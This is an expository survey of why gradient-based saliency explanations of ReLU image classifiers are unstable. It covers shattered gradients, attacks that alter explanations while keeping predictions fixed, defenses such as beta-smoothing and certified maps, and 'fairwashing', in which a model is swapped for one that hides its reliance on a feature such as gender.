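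Balduzzi and colleagues found the same differences with real images. They gave batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs to convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers, all with batch normalization, and measured how widely each batch's gradients spread over different directions, relative to a matrix of random numbers. As depth increased, the spread approached that of the random matrix much faster in networks without skip connections than in residual networks, where a smaller β slowed the approach. The images in each batch were random, so this result again concerns typical pairs. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) still lists shattering among the problems that residual connections reduce.

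### Starting from a linear network

If shattering makes deep networks hard to train, a network that starts without any should train well even if it has no skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with a "looks linear" initialization. Each hidden value x goes through two ReLUs, one receiving x and the other −x, and the next layer starts with mirrored weights W and −W. The result is

```
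W ReLU(x) − W ReLU(−x) = W x
```

so the whole network begins as a linear function with the same gradient everywhere. Training then moves the two copies of W apart. If a single weight starts as 3 and −3 and moves to 3 and −2.5, the slope is 3 for positive x and 2.5 for negative x, and the network has acquired a slope jump of 0.5.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" trained thin convolutional networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR-10, ten for each depth and design. The accuracy of the plain ReLU networks fell steadily with depth, and at 198 layers it was below the 40% that a linear classifier reaches. Networks with the "looks linear" initialization, which prevents shattering at the start of training, performed about as well as residual networks. This supports the claim that shattering at the start hinders training. It leaves open how stable the gradients are after training, because training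 changes the jumps in slope between regions and the experiment recorded only accuracy.

### After training

The theorems all concern gradients with respect to units, which determine how the weights change in training, and they all assume random initial weights. The restriction to unit gradients matters little for explanations, since an input feature can take the place of unit n in the path count, and the one-input experiment measured the slope with respect to the input directly. The restriction to random weights matters much more, because people explain the predictions of trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, and call its effect on training an open problem.

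Some evidence supports their expectation. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, computed an upper bound on the number of regions within a sphere around a point, and found that region boundaries tend to move away from the training examples during training. Fewer units therefore switch on or off between a training example and a close neighbor, so by the path count their gradients should be more correlated.

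Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, compared gradients across region boundaries in networks trained to classify handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. From each of 1,000 test images, they moved a short distance in 100 random directions along which all class scores stay constant within the image's region. In every new region, they computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores and measured its cosine similarity to the gradient at the original image. The similarities were high, and batch normalization lowered them slightly.

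This test is nearly ideal for checking whether an explanation stays stable when the output barely changes, but three layers are too few to show an effect of depth. Even in the random model, a pair that differs in 10% of the units still has a correlation of 0.9³ = 0.73 after three layers, so high similarity in a network this small is not evidence that training has removed any shattering. Zhang and Wu state that similarity falls rapidly with depth, but they cite Balduzzi and colleagues for this claim. Comparisons of neighboring affine maps in larger trained image and language models are more relevant to the question.

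For deep trained networks, the most systematic measurements concern weight gradients, the slopes of the training loss with respect to the weights. In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and compared the gradients of 100 pairs of image batches. In plain networks of 16 to 40 layers, the most opposed pairs of gradients pointed in more strongly opposite directions as depth increased. Adding either skip connections or batch normalization reduced this conflict, but it still grew with depth. With both, it stayed relatively low even at 100 layers. In *Is Batch Norm unique?* (2020), most other normalization methods combined with skip connections also avoided such conflict during the first 2,000 training steps of a 26-layer residual network.

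This result resembles the theorems in that countering the effect of depth again takes both skip connections and normalization, but it does not confirm them, because it concerns a different quantity. Sankararaman and colleagues count only negative correlations as a problem. When two gradients are perpendicular, a training step based on one batch has little effect on the loss for the other, so they regard a concentration of similarities around zero as a good sign. For explanations, a similarity of zero is already a failure. They also summarize the earlier work as showing that gradients become more negatively correlated with depth, while the theorem gives a positive correlation that shrinks toward zero.

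*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) examined input gradients in trained networks. It measured how grainy saliency maps are by the average spatial frequency of the gradient, which is higher when neighboring pixels have very different values. In convolutional networks without skip connections or batch normalization, trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with a smoothed version of ReLU (both in units of 1/10,000). So the kink in ReLU accounts for much of the graininess. Varying the depth, however, had little effect on how quickly the high frequencies died away.

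This result is some evidence against strong shattering after training, because one might expect deeper networks to have grainier maps if depth turned trained gradients into white noise. The evidence is indirect, since graininess describes differences between neighboring pixels within one map, whereas shattering concerns the maps of two different inputs. How grainy a map is doesn't determine how much it changes from one image to the next.

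## Image changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

A photograph at the size most image classifiers take has about 150,000 pixel values, so someone trying to change its explanation has many small changes to choose from. Zhang and Wu moved digit images in random directions, which shows how much the gradient differs at a typical neighbor. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the worst neighbor instead. They looked for images that seemed identical to the original to a person and got the same label from an image classifier, but received a very different explanation.

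### Searching for the worst neighbor

Ghorbani and colleagues write the search as a maximization with two constraints:

```
maximize    D( I(x), I(x + δ) )
subject to  |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i
            predicted class of x + δ = predicted class of x
```

Here I(x) is the explanation of image x, D measures how much two explanations differ, and ε is the most any pixel value can change, on a scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, they attacked SqueezeNet, a small pretrained network, on 512 images that it classified correctly. For CIFAR-10, they trained their own convolutional network, which reached 73% accuracy.

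Ghorbani and colleagues tested three explanation methods. The simplest takes the absolute value of each gradient entry. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at 100 points on the line from a reference image to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They scaled every map to sum to one, so a map that only becomes brighter overall does not count as changed.

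The baseline moved every pixel value up or down by ε at random. Each optimized attack took 300 small steps toward one of three goals: lowering the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, moving the importance map's center of mass as far as possible, or concentrating importance in a region chosen in advance. On a photograph of a trailer truck, the chosen-region attack with ε = 8 moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, but the network still predicted a trailer truck.

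Ghorbani and colleagues scored the attacks by counting how many of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, and by computing the rank correlation, which compares the order of importance over the whole image. With ε = 8, random changes alone reduced the average overlap between the two sets of top pixels to less than 30% for all three methods. (Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%, since an image has about 50,000 pixels.) The optimized attacks lowered both scores much further, but the paper shows those results as curves and prints no averages. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack, and the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet images.

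These scores can exaggerate the change a viewer would notice. Random changes reduced the overlap but left the general shape of the map mostly intact, probably because many pixels have nearly equal importance, so their ranks change easily. The shift in the map's center of mass agreed best with the visible change, and random changes moved it only a little.

Influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training images that affected it most, share this weakness with pixel maps. On a classifier of roses and sunflowers, a single optimized step with ε = 8 left, on average, only two of the top five training images in place. The top images for one correctly classified sunflower changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

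### Why aimed changes beat random ones

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the effect to nonlinearity and to the number of input features. Take a model with one smooth unit, S = g(w · x), where w is a list of weights of total length 1. Its gradient is g′(w · x) times w. A small change δ in the input alters every entry of the gradient by the same relative amount,

```
relative change = (w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)
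```

Suppose the d weights all have the same size, 1/√d. If δ moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ is ε√d. If the signs are random instead, w · δ typically has a magnitude of about ε. For 150,000 pixel values, √d is about 390, so the change that follows the weights' signs has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one, even though both move each pixel value by the same amount.

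The one-unit model explains why the effect grows with dimension, but not why the map's pattern changes. Every entry changes by the same factor, so a map scaled to sum to one stays the same. The input direction that changes the gradient fastest also changes the output fastest. Changing the pattern requires at least two units. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a layer of units whose weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. In this layer, the gradient changes fastest when the input moves along the weight vector of one particular unit, while the output changes fastest along a combination of all the weight vectors. An attacker can therefore change the explanation a lot while changing the output only a little. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the two directions in a trained network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, after replacing ReLU with a smooth function, and concluded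 that the directions can be perpendicular.

### A score for local stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability with a number that does not depend on a choice of top pixels. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest rate at which the explanation changes within a small distance of the input:

```
L(x) = largest value of  ||h(x) − h(x')|| / ||x − x'||   over all x' within r of x
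```

where h(x) is the explanation of x. They approximate the maximum with an automatic search that evaluates 200 candidate inputs, or 40 for slow methods, so they probably miss the worst case for large images. For data with categories, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real test examples within distance r. This resembles the nearest-neighbor test of Chu and colleagues, but it keeps the worst neighbor and divides by how far away it is.

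For the gradient of a ReLU network, the measure depends on both the size of the jump and the region margin. In the two-unit network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2), the gradient at (1.00, 1.01) stays the same until the boundary, 0.01/√2 away, and then jumps by 4√2. The largest ratio is therefore 4√2 / (0.01/√2) = 800. An input ten times closer to the boundary would score 8,000, and an input on the boundary has no finite score. If the radius r is smaller than the margin, the score is 0, so the score depends heavily on r. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who used r = 0.1, treat the score only as a way to compare methods. The maps being compared must also be on a common scale, because multiplying a map by ten multiplies its score by ten.

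"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" compares seven methods, including LIME, SHAP (which divides the output among the features by a rule from game theory) and several based on gradients. On handwritten digits, adding a little random noise barely changed the predicted probability but changed the explanations considerably. LIME and the other methods that perturb the input and observe the output were less stable than the gradient-based ones. The paper also tests a ResNet (a residual network) on a photograph of a bull mastiff, searching for the nearby image whose explanation differs most. The network gave that breed a probability of 0.7308 on the original and 0.7307 on the nearby image, but the two gradient maps looked very different.

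### Copying the explanation of another image

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal than moving importance to another part of the image. They choose a complete map in advance and look for a version of the image whose explanation matches it pixel by pixel. In their best-known example, the explanation of the altered image is a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". They use gradient descent to minimize

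```
||h(x') − h_target||²  +  γ ||g(x') − g(x)||²
```

where x is the original image, x' the altered one, h the explanation and g the list of class outputs. The first term pulls the explanation toward the target, the second holds the outputs where they were, and γ sets the balance. After every step they push pixel values that have left the valid range back into it.

Plain gradient descent fails on this objective when the network uses ReLU. Reducing the first term requires the derivative of the explanation with respect to each pixel. The explanation is itself a gradient, so this is a second derivative of the network. Within a linear region it is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in. At a boundary the explanation jumps, and the derivative does not exist.

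Dombrowski and colleagues therefore search on a smoothed copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus:

```
softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt))
```

The search replaces ReLU with softplus, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a stretch about 8/β wide. A unit near its boundary is therefore already partly on, and the search can find changes that would turn it on further. When β is large, softplus is very close to ReLU. The supplement to *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes raising β from 10 to 100 during the search, which helps slightly. The altered image is then evaluated on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution.

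The attack worked on six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward, dividing it among the inputs of each unit according to a fixed rule. Pattern attribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns before computing a gradient. The main tests used VGG-16 with 100 random ImageNet photographs per method, and the target for each photograph was the explanation of a second random photograph. Results were comparable on three other image networks, and the attack also succeeded on CIFAR-10.

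| What they compared | Result on VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| Predicted class, before and after | unchanged for every image |
| List of class outputs, before and after | median difference of order 0.001 |
| New explanation and target map | correlation plotted on a scale marked 0.7 to 0.9 |
| New image and original image | correlation plotted on a scale marked 0.990 to 1.000 |

Dombrowski and colleagues give the correlations only as box plots. They also report a squared error between the maps of less than one billionth, but this by itself does not show that the maps are similar. Each map sums to one over about 50,000 pixels, so an average entry is about 0.00002, and its square is also less than one billionth.

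A NeurIPS reviewer of *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced the targeted attack, and doubted that the paper's other contributions were enough for the conference. After the authors replied, the reviewer wrote that they had clarified the difference very well, and adjusted the score. Another reviewer called the manipulation new, though anticipated by earlier research. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack concentrates importance in a chosen region, but it does not reproduce a whole map, and it keeps only the predicted label fixed.

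Dombrowski and colleagues add that holding only the predicted label fixed often lets the outputs change significantly. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which reports no significant change in the network's confidence. Still, holding all the outputs fixed makes the result easier to interpret, because the change in the explanation map can't then be attributed to a change in the probabilities.

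### Corners in the surface of constant output

The inputs that give the same output form a surface, or a curve if there are two features. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attack that holds the output fixed moves the input along the surface, and the explanation changes as fast as the surface turns.

In the two-unit network, the gradient can change while the output stays the same. At (1.000, 1.010) the output is 2.01 and the gradient is (1, 1). The line of constant output through this point runs straight to the diagonal at (1.005, 1.005). Past the diagonal, the second unit is on and the formula is −3x1 + 5x2, so the line turns by 76 degrees and continues straight in the direction (5, 3) to (1.010, 1.008). The output there is −3.030 + 5.040 = 2.01, as before, but the gradient is (−3, 5).

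In any number of dimensions, a ReLU network's surface is a piece of a hyperplane inside each linear region, with zero curvature. The surface can bend only at region boundaries. Any bend there turns it by a finite angle over zero distance, so the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds off the corner by spreading the same turn over a short distance, which makes the curvature finite.

The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues applies to such smoothed networks. They scale the gradient to length one, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. For two nearby inputs p and q with the same output, they prove

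```
||h(p) − h(q)||  ≤  λ × d(p, q)  ≤  β × C × d(p, q)
```

where h is the scaled gradient, λ is the largest curvature of the surface in the neighborhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q within the surface, and C depends on the weights. The proof starts from the fact that the slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most β/4. This limits the second derivatives of the whole network to β times a constant built from the sizes of the weight matrices. The curvature of the surface is the second derivative along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, which the theorem assumes is never below some positive number in the neighborhood. So the curvature is also at most a constant times β. Adding up the turns along the shortest path gives the bound.

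The path matters because it can be longer than the straight line. In the two-unit example, the points are 0.0102 apart, but the path along the line of constant output is 0.0129 long. On a strongly folded surface, two nearly identical images could be far apart when measured along it, and the bound would then allow a large change in explanation even with modest curvature.

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the ReLU network itself. For a smoothed network, a smaller β lowers the bound. But C is a product of the sizes of all the layers' weights, some of them squared, so for a network as deep as VGG-16 the bound is probably far above any change that occurs. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a related bound on how fast the gradient can change and conceded that such bounds are rarely tight in practice. The theorem is therefore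 better evidence about the source of the instability than about its size.

Dombrowski and colleagues deliberately limit the bound to movement along the surface. They object to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's suggestion of bounding a local Lipschitz constant because an explanation should change when a small change to the image drastically alters the output, and such a bound would keep the explanation nearly the same.

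### Smoothing only the explanation

The bound suggests a fix that Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the predictions, but the explanations come from a copy that uses softplus with a small β, around 1, in place of ReLU. For all six explanation methods, lowering β made the maps of manipulated images less like the attacker's target and more like the original explanation.

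An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on the smoothed and unsmoothed versions of the gradient and of relevance propagation. The smoothed maps were further from the target, even though the attack changed the images by as much or more. Smoothing gave the same protection as SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, but needed one pass through the network instead of 10 to 50.

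The skeptical reviewer asked whether β-smoothing still explains the original network, since it computes the gradient of a different one. Applied to the two-unit network, β-smoothing gives these maps for the two inputs with output 2.01:

| Activation | Map at (1.000, 1.010) | Map at (1.010, 1.008) | Smoothed output at the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.00, 1.00) | (−3.00, 5.00) | 2.01 |
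| Softplus, β = 100 | (−0.08, 2.08) | (−1.20, 3.20) | 2.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (−0.90, 2.90) | (−1.02, 3.02) | 1.75 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (−1.11, 2.87) | (−1.12, 2.88) | −0.62 |

At β = 1 the maps are almost identical, so the attack barely changes the explanation. Both maps are close to (−1, 3), the average of the two exact gradients, which doesn't match the ReLU network's gradient in either region. The smoothed network also outputs −0.62 where the ReLU network outputs 2.01. Smoothing therefore makes the explanation more stable but less exact. At β = 100 the output is almost right, but the maps still differ a lot. The effect is so strong here because the inputs lie very close to the boundary compared with the width of the softplus. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) similarly finds, from a quadratic approximation, that making its own method more robust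 makes the explanations less accurate to the model.

Dombrowski and colleagues have evidence that the smoothed map is informative about the original network. They set pixels to zero from most to least important and tracked accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell faster with the smoothed map than with the plain gradient, and about as fast as with SmoothGrad. This supports the ranking of the pixels but doesn't test whether the smoothed slopes are right, because a map can rank pixels well and still be wrong about the effect of a small change to one of them.

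### Whether the method or the network is at fault

Many researchers conclude from such attacks that the explanation methods are unreliable, because they assume that similar inputs should have similar explanations. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) lists this among the criteria that a faithful method must meet. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, a doctor uses the saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If two images look the same and are both classified as malignant, their maps should not indicate different biopsy sites.

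Ghorbani and colleagues nevertheless defend the methods. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at a particular input, and the attack changes the input. The measurements before and after the attack are both correct ("it's doing what it is supposed to do"), and the maps differ because the network is fragile. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, also attributes manipulated maps to the network, specifically to its non-smooth decision boundaries. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues more generally that a model can reach the same label in many ways, because a complicated calculation ends in one of a few classes. If the reasoning changed, a faithful method has to produce different scores.

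Dombrowski and colleagues thought the earlier attack left the question open because it might have changed the outputs, so they held the outputs fixed. The two-unit network shows that this isn't enough to settle the question. Its outputs at (1.000, 1.010) and (1.010, 1.008) are exactly equal, but the second unit is off at one point and on at the other, so the network computes them with two different formulas.

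Each of the two gradients is the network's true slope at its input, so the defense of the method is correct by its own standard. A method that returned similar maps for both inputs would misstate the slope for at least one of them.

Suppose someone cares about changes of 0.1 in x1. From (1.010, 1.008), the output falls to 1.71 after raising x1 by 0.1 and to 1.92 after lowering it by 0.1. The gradient of −3 correctly predicts the result of the increase, but it predicts 2.31 for the decrease. As critics say, the map misleads anyone who reads it as a description of the neighborhood. Another linear explanation would not fix this, because the output falls in both directions and no single weight for x1 can have the right sign for both.

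The gradient therefore correctly describes the effect of infinitely small changes, but its users usually want to know about larger ones. The problem at that scale is partly that the network has no single slope and partly that the explanation gives only one. Similar inputs should get similar explanations only if the network treats them alike. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes this as an inevitable trade-off, since a faithful explanation of a very sensitive model must be sensitive too. It also cites a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models receive more robust explanations than non-robust ones.

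Which failing matters more depends on the explanation's purpose, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede. They imagine a classifier that relies both on the object in an image and on background noise that differs from image to image. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, even if it makes the map unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the object needs the stable part, and in this case Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require the explanation to be more robust than the model. The doctor in the biopsy example seems closer to the second case. But if the doctor is deciding whether to trust the network at all, a map that hides the network's reliance on noise would be more dangerous than an unstable one.

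### Attacks, defenses and guarantees in 2025 and 2026

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, restates the original result as a general mathematical fact, that a small input change can preserve a ReLU network's prediction while changing its explanation by an amount that "can be made arbitrarily large". This cannot be true of the gradient of a fixed network. The network has finitely many regions and so finitely many gradients, so the difference between any two gradients is bounded. The change is unlimited only if one may also choose the network, for instance by scaling up a unit's outgoing weights.

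*eXIAA* (2025) presents another attack on the explanations of image classifiers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the problem to vision-language models, which process images and text together, and notes that earlier work on the robustness of models such as CLIP mostly concerned their predictions. It also cites attacks that make only sparse changes to the image, and attacks on LIME and SHAP in cybersecurity. Attackers can alter the model instead of the input, as in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020).

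Much recent work on defenses concerns adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause mistakes. Its aim is to stabilize the outputs, but Lee and colleagues pointed out that it may indirectly help stabilize the gradients too. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains mathematically why the saliency maps of such networks are sparse, with most of the importance on a few pixels. The training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and such penalties are known to push many entries to zero. In experiments, the training did reduce that sum.

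Shorter gradients also limit slope jumps, since two gradients cannot differ by more than their combined length. They do not limit changes in the scaled map, which is what viewers usually see. This may partly explain the mixed results in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). Adversarial training made maps sparser and more stable under random noise, but the explanations were sometimes brittle. The paper proposes smoothing the network's internal feature maps as well. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises a separate concern, that defenses against explanation attacks preserve the shape or stability of a map without ensuring that the model uses the right features.

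None of these defenses guarantees that an attack will fail. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) certify individual pixels, whereas earlier certificates bounded one similarity score for the whole image. They add random noise to the image 100 times, compute a map each time, and mark the top K% of pixels in each map as important. They certify a pixel if they can conclude with high statistical confidence that it is important in more than 75% of noisy maps, or unimportant in more than 75%. Otherwise they abstain. No change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.10 can alter a certified pixel's status. The certificate applies to this majority vote and not to the exact gradient at the image.

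They tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels in input-layer maps from the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Relevance propagation did much better, and the best method was RISE, which hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by how the output responds. Maps were more stable at the last layer, where they are coarser. But the plain gradient had a very high share of certified pixels there even though its maps showed an almost constant grid pattern that located objects no better than chance, so a high share doesn't mean that a map is useful.

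The share also depends on K. If the pixels were ranked at random, each would be in the top half of about 50% of the noisy maps, too few for a certificate at K = 50. At K = 5, each would be among the unimportant pixels in 95% of the maps, so nearly all of them would be certified as unimportant.

The certified radius of 0.10 is also small compared with the attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed a change of 8 out of 255 in each of 150,000 pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change has a Euclidean length of about 12, which is about 120 times the certified radius. A change of length 0.10 spread evenly over the image would move each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

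Researchers disagree about how much a stable explanation would prove. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that insights shared by several robust interpretations deserve more trust. Agreement between methods is a reasonable check, but the smoothed two-unit network shows that robustness alone does not guarantee faithfulness. Its map is about (−1.1, 2.9) at both inputs and would survive any small attack, but the network's actual slope is (1, 1) at one input and (−3, 5) at the other.

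## Two classifiers with the same predictions and different explanations

Attacks on images change the input, but the owner of a network can instead replace the network with one that makes the same predictions and has different explanations. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that such a replacement exists for any classifier, provided the data fill only a thin part of the input space.

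### Slopes that no example constrains

Suppose a model computes f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 and x1 = x2 in every example, as happens when two columns of a table record the same measurement. Adding k(x2 − x1) to the score changes no prediction on the data, but it changes the gradient by (−k, k). With k = 4, the formula becomes −3x1 + 5x2, and the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (−3, 5). Both formulas give 4 at (2, 2). Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

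These are also the gradients on the two sides of the diagonal in the two-unit network from earlier, because in both cases the two formulas agree along the diagonal. In that network the diagonal was a region boundary, and here it is the line that contains the data. The earlier example compared one network's explanations of two inputs, whereas this one compares two models' explanations of the same input. The gradients on either side of a boundary can differ only in the one direction perpendicular to it, but if the data vary in d directions within a space of D features, the gradients of two models whose formulas agree on the data can differ in D − d directions.

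A ReLU network with one hidden layer can include the extra term k(x2 − x1) exactly by adding one unit. The unit computes ReLU(x2 − x1 + c), and the output layer multiplies the result by k and subtracts kc. The constant c is large enough to keep the unit on for every realistic input, so the unit adds no region boundary near the data. Each model's gradient is exact for that model, so we cannot use exactness to decide which gradient explains the predictions.

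### The theorem

Images are also redundant, though less obviously than duplicate columns. Most arrays of pixel values look like static rather than realistic photographs. Many researchers assume that realistic inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The tangent space at a point is the set of directions in which one can move slightly and stay on the surface.

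Anders and colleagues assume that all data lie exactly on a smooth surface S with d dimensions, where d is much smaller than the number of features D. They prove that for any classifier g with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier with the same output as g everywhere on S, and therefore the same training, validation and test error. At every point of S, the second classifier's gradient matches the target map with a mean squared error of at most d/D, provided the entries of both lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

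The proof keeps the d slopes along the surface and sets the other D − d slopes to the target's values. Near the surface, the new function equals the old function's value at the corresponding surface point, plus each chosen slope times the distance moved in its direction. A standard technique glues these local pieces into one smooth function. The D − d free entries match the target exactly, and each of the other d entries has a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most d/D. A similar argument covers gradient times input and the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

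The bound is weaker than it looks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the manifold had 150 dimensions, the bound would be about 0.05. A target map that is near zero at most pixels can have a mean squared entry below 0.05, and a map that looks nothing like the target could then satisfy the bound. The proof is more informative. It shows that only the part of the target along the manifold is missing. Making the free slopes, which point off the manifold, very large makes the fixed slopes along it negligible in comparison.

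Other constructions need no assumption about where the data lie. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two classifiers can assign the same label to every possible input and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except in a small region around the decision boundary. This construction preserves only the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), by Srinivas and Fleuret, shows that adding the same function to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities. The added function cancels when we explain the difference between two scores, but that explanation can still differ between classifiers in directions in which the data do not vary.

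### A bank that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that scores loan applicants by logistic regression on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The weights reveal severe discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the two classifiers compare as follows.

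| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Original weights times features | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Manipulated weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | |
| Manipulated weights times features | 0.90 | 200.05 | −200.00 | 0.95 |

When the absolute values in each map are scaled to sum to one, the manipulation reduces gender's share of the gradient from 90% to less than 0.1%. But the weight on gender is still 0.9, because gender varies independently of the other features and the predictions therefore determine its weight. So the manipulation fools only someone who looks at relative importance. To hide the weight itself, the bank would need a feature that duplicates gender, such as the applicant's title (Mr or Ms). It could then move the whole 0.9 onto that feature.

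### Manipulated image classifiers

For a neural network on curved data, no formula gives the second classifier, so Anders and colleagues trained a copy of each network to keep the original outputs but produce a picture of the number 42 as its explanation of every image. They did this for the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. On test images, the structural similarity between these explanations and the target picture was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The table shows how well each copy preserved the original's behavior, with ranges over the four methods.

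| Dataset | Network | Original accuracy | Manipulated accuracy | Mean squared change in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.006–0.009 |

The predictions match closely on Fashion-MNIST and less closely on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by up to 0.9 percentage points. A mean squared change of 0.009 is a root-mean-square change of nearly 0.1 in class probabilities, so those two networks do not have the same predictions in the theorem's sense. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had earlier altered the explanations of three ImageNet classifiers, reducing accuracy by about two percentage points.

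### Free slopes without a manipulator

Ordinary training can also leave arbitrary slopes in directions where the data doesn't vary. Suppose gradient descent fits a linear model to the target x1 + x2, again with x1 = x2 in every example. Every example is a multiple of (1, 1), so each training step also changes the weights by a multiple of (1, 1). Training brings the sum of the weights to 2 but never changes their difference. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (1, 1), while weights that start at (−2, 2) end at (−1, 3).

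A similar effect occurs in ReLU networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the data lie in a flat subspace, training leaves a large gradient perpendicular to it, and that the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, counteracts this. In the example, it shrinks the difference between the weights toward zero, so the model ends near (1, 1) wherever training starts.

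It is less clear how much of the gradient in a realistic network is left over from its random initialization. Anders and colleagues describe the slopes outside the manifold as essentially random. But in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether this leftover component explains the poor quality of gradients in standard image models, and concluded that initialization plays little role after training.

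The random start can also affect explanations if it leads networks to learn different features. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares pairs of text classifiers that differ only in their initial weights and agree on the vast majority of predictions. For integrated gradients, the overlap between the top 25% of features, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, fell to almost 0.5. About two thirds of each model's top features were therefore also in the other's, compared with a quarter expected by chance. The comparison does not separate slopes along the data from slopes outside it, so it cannot show which kind differed.

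### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Two classifiers that agree everywhere on the surface also have the same slopes along it. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the part of the explanation that lies in the tangent space. In the two-feature example, both (1, 1) and (−3, 5) project to (1, 1). In the loan example, both sets of weights project to about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender is again the dominant feature.

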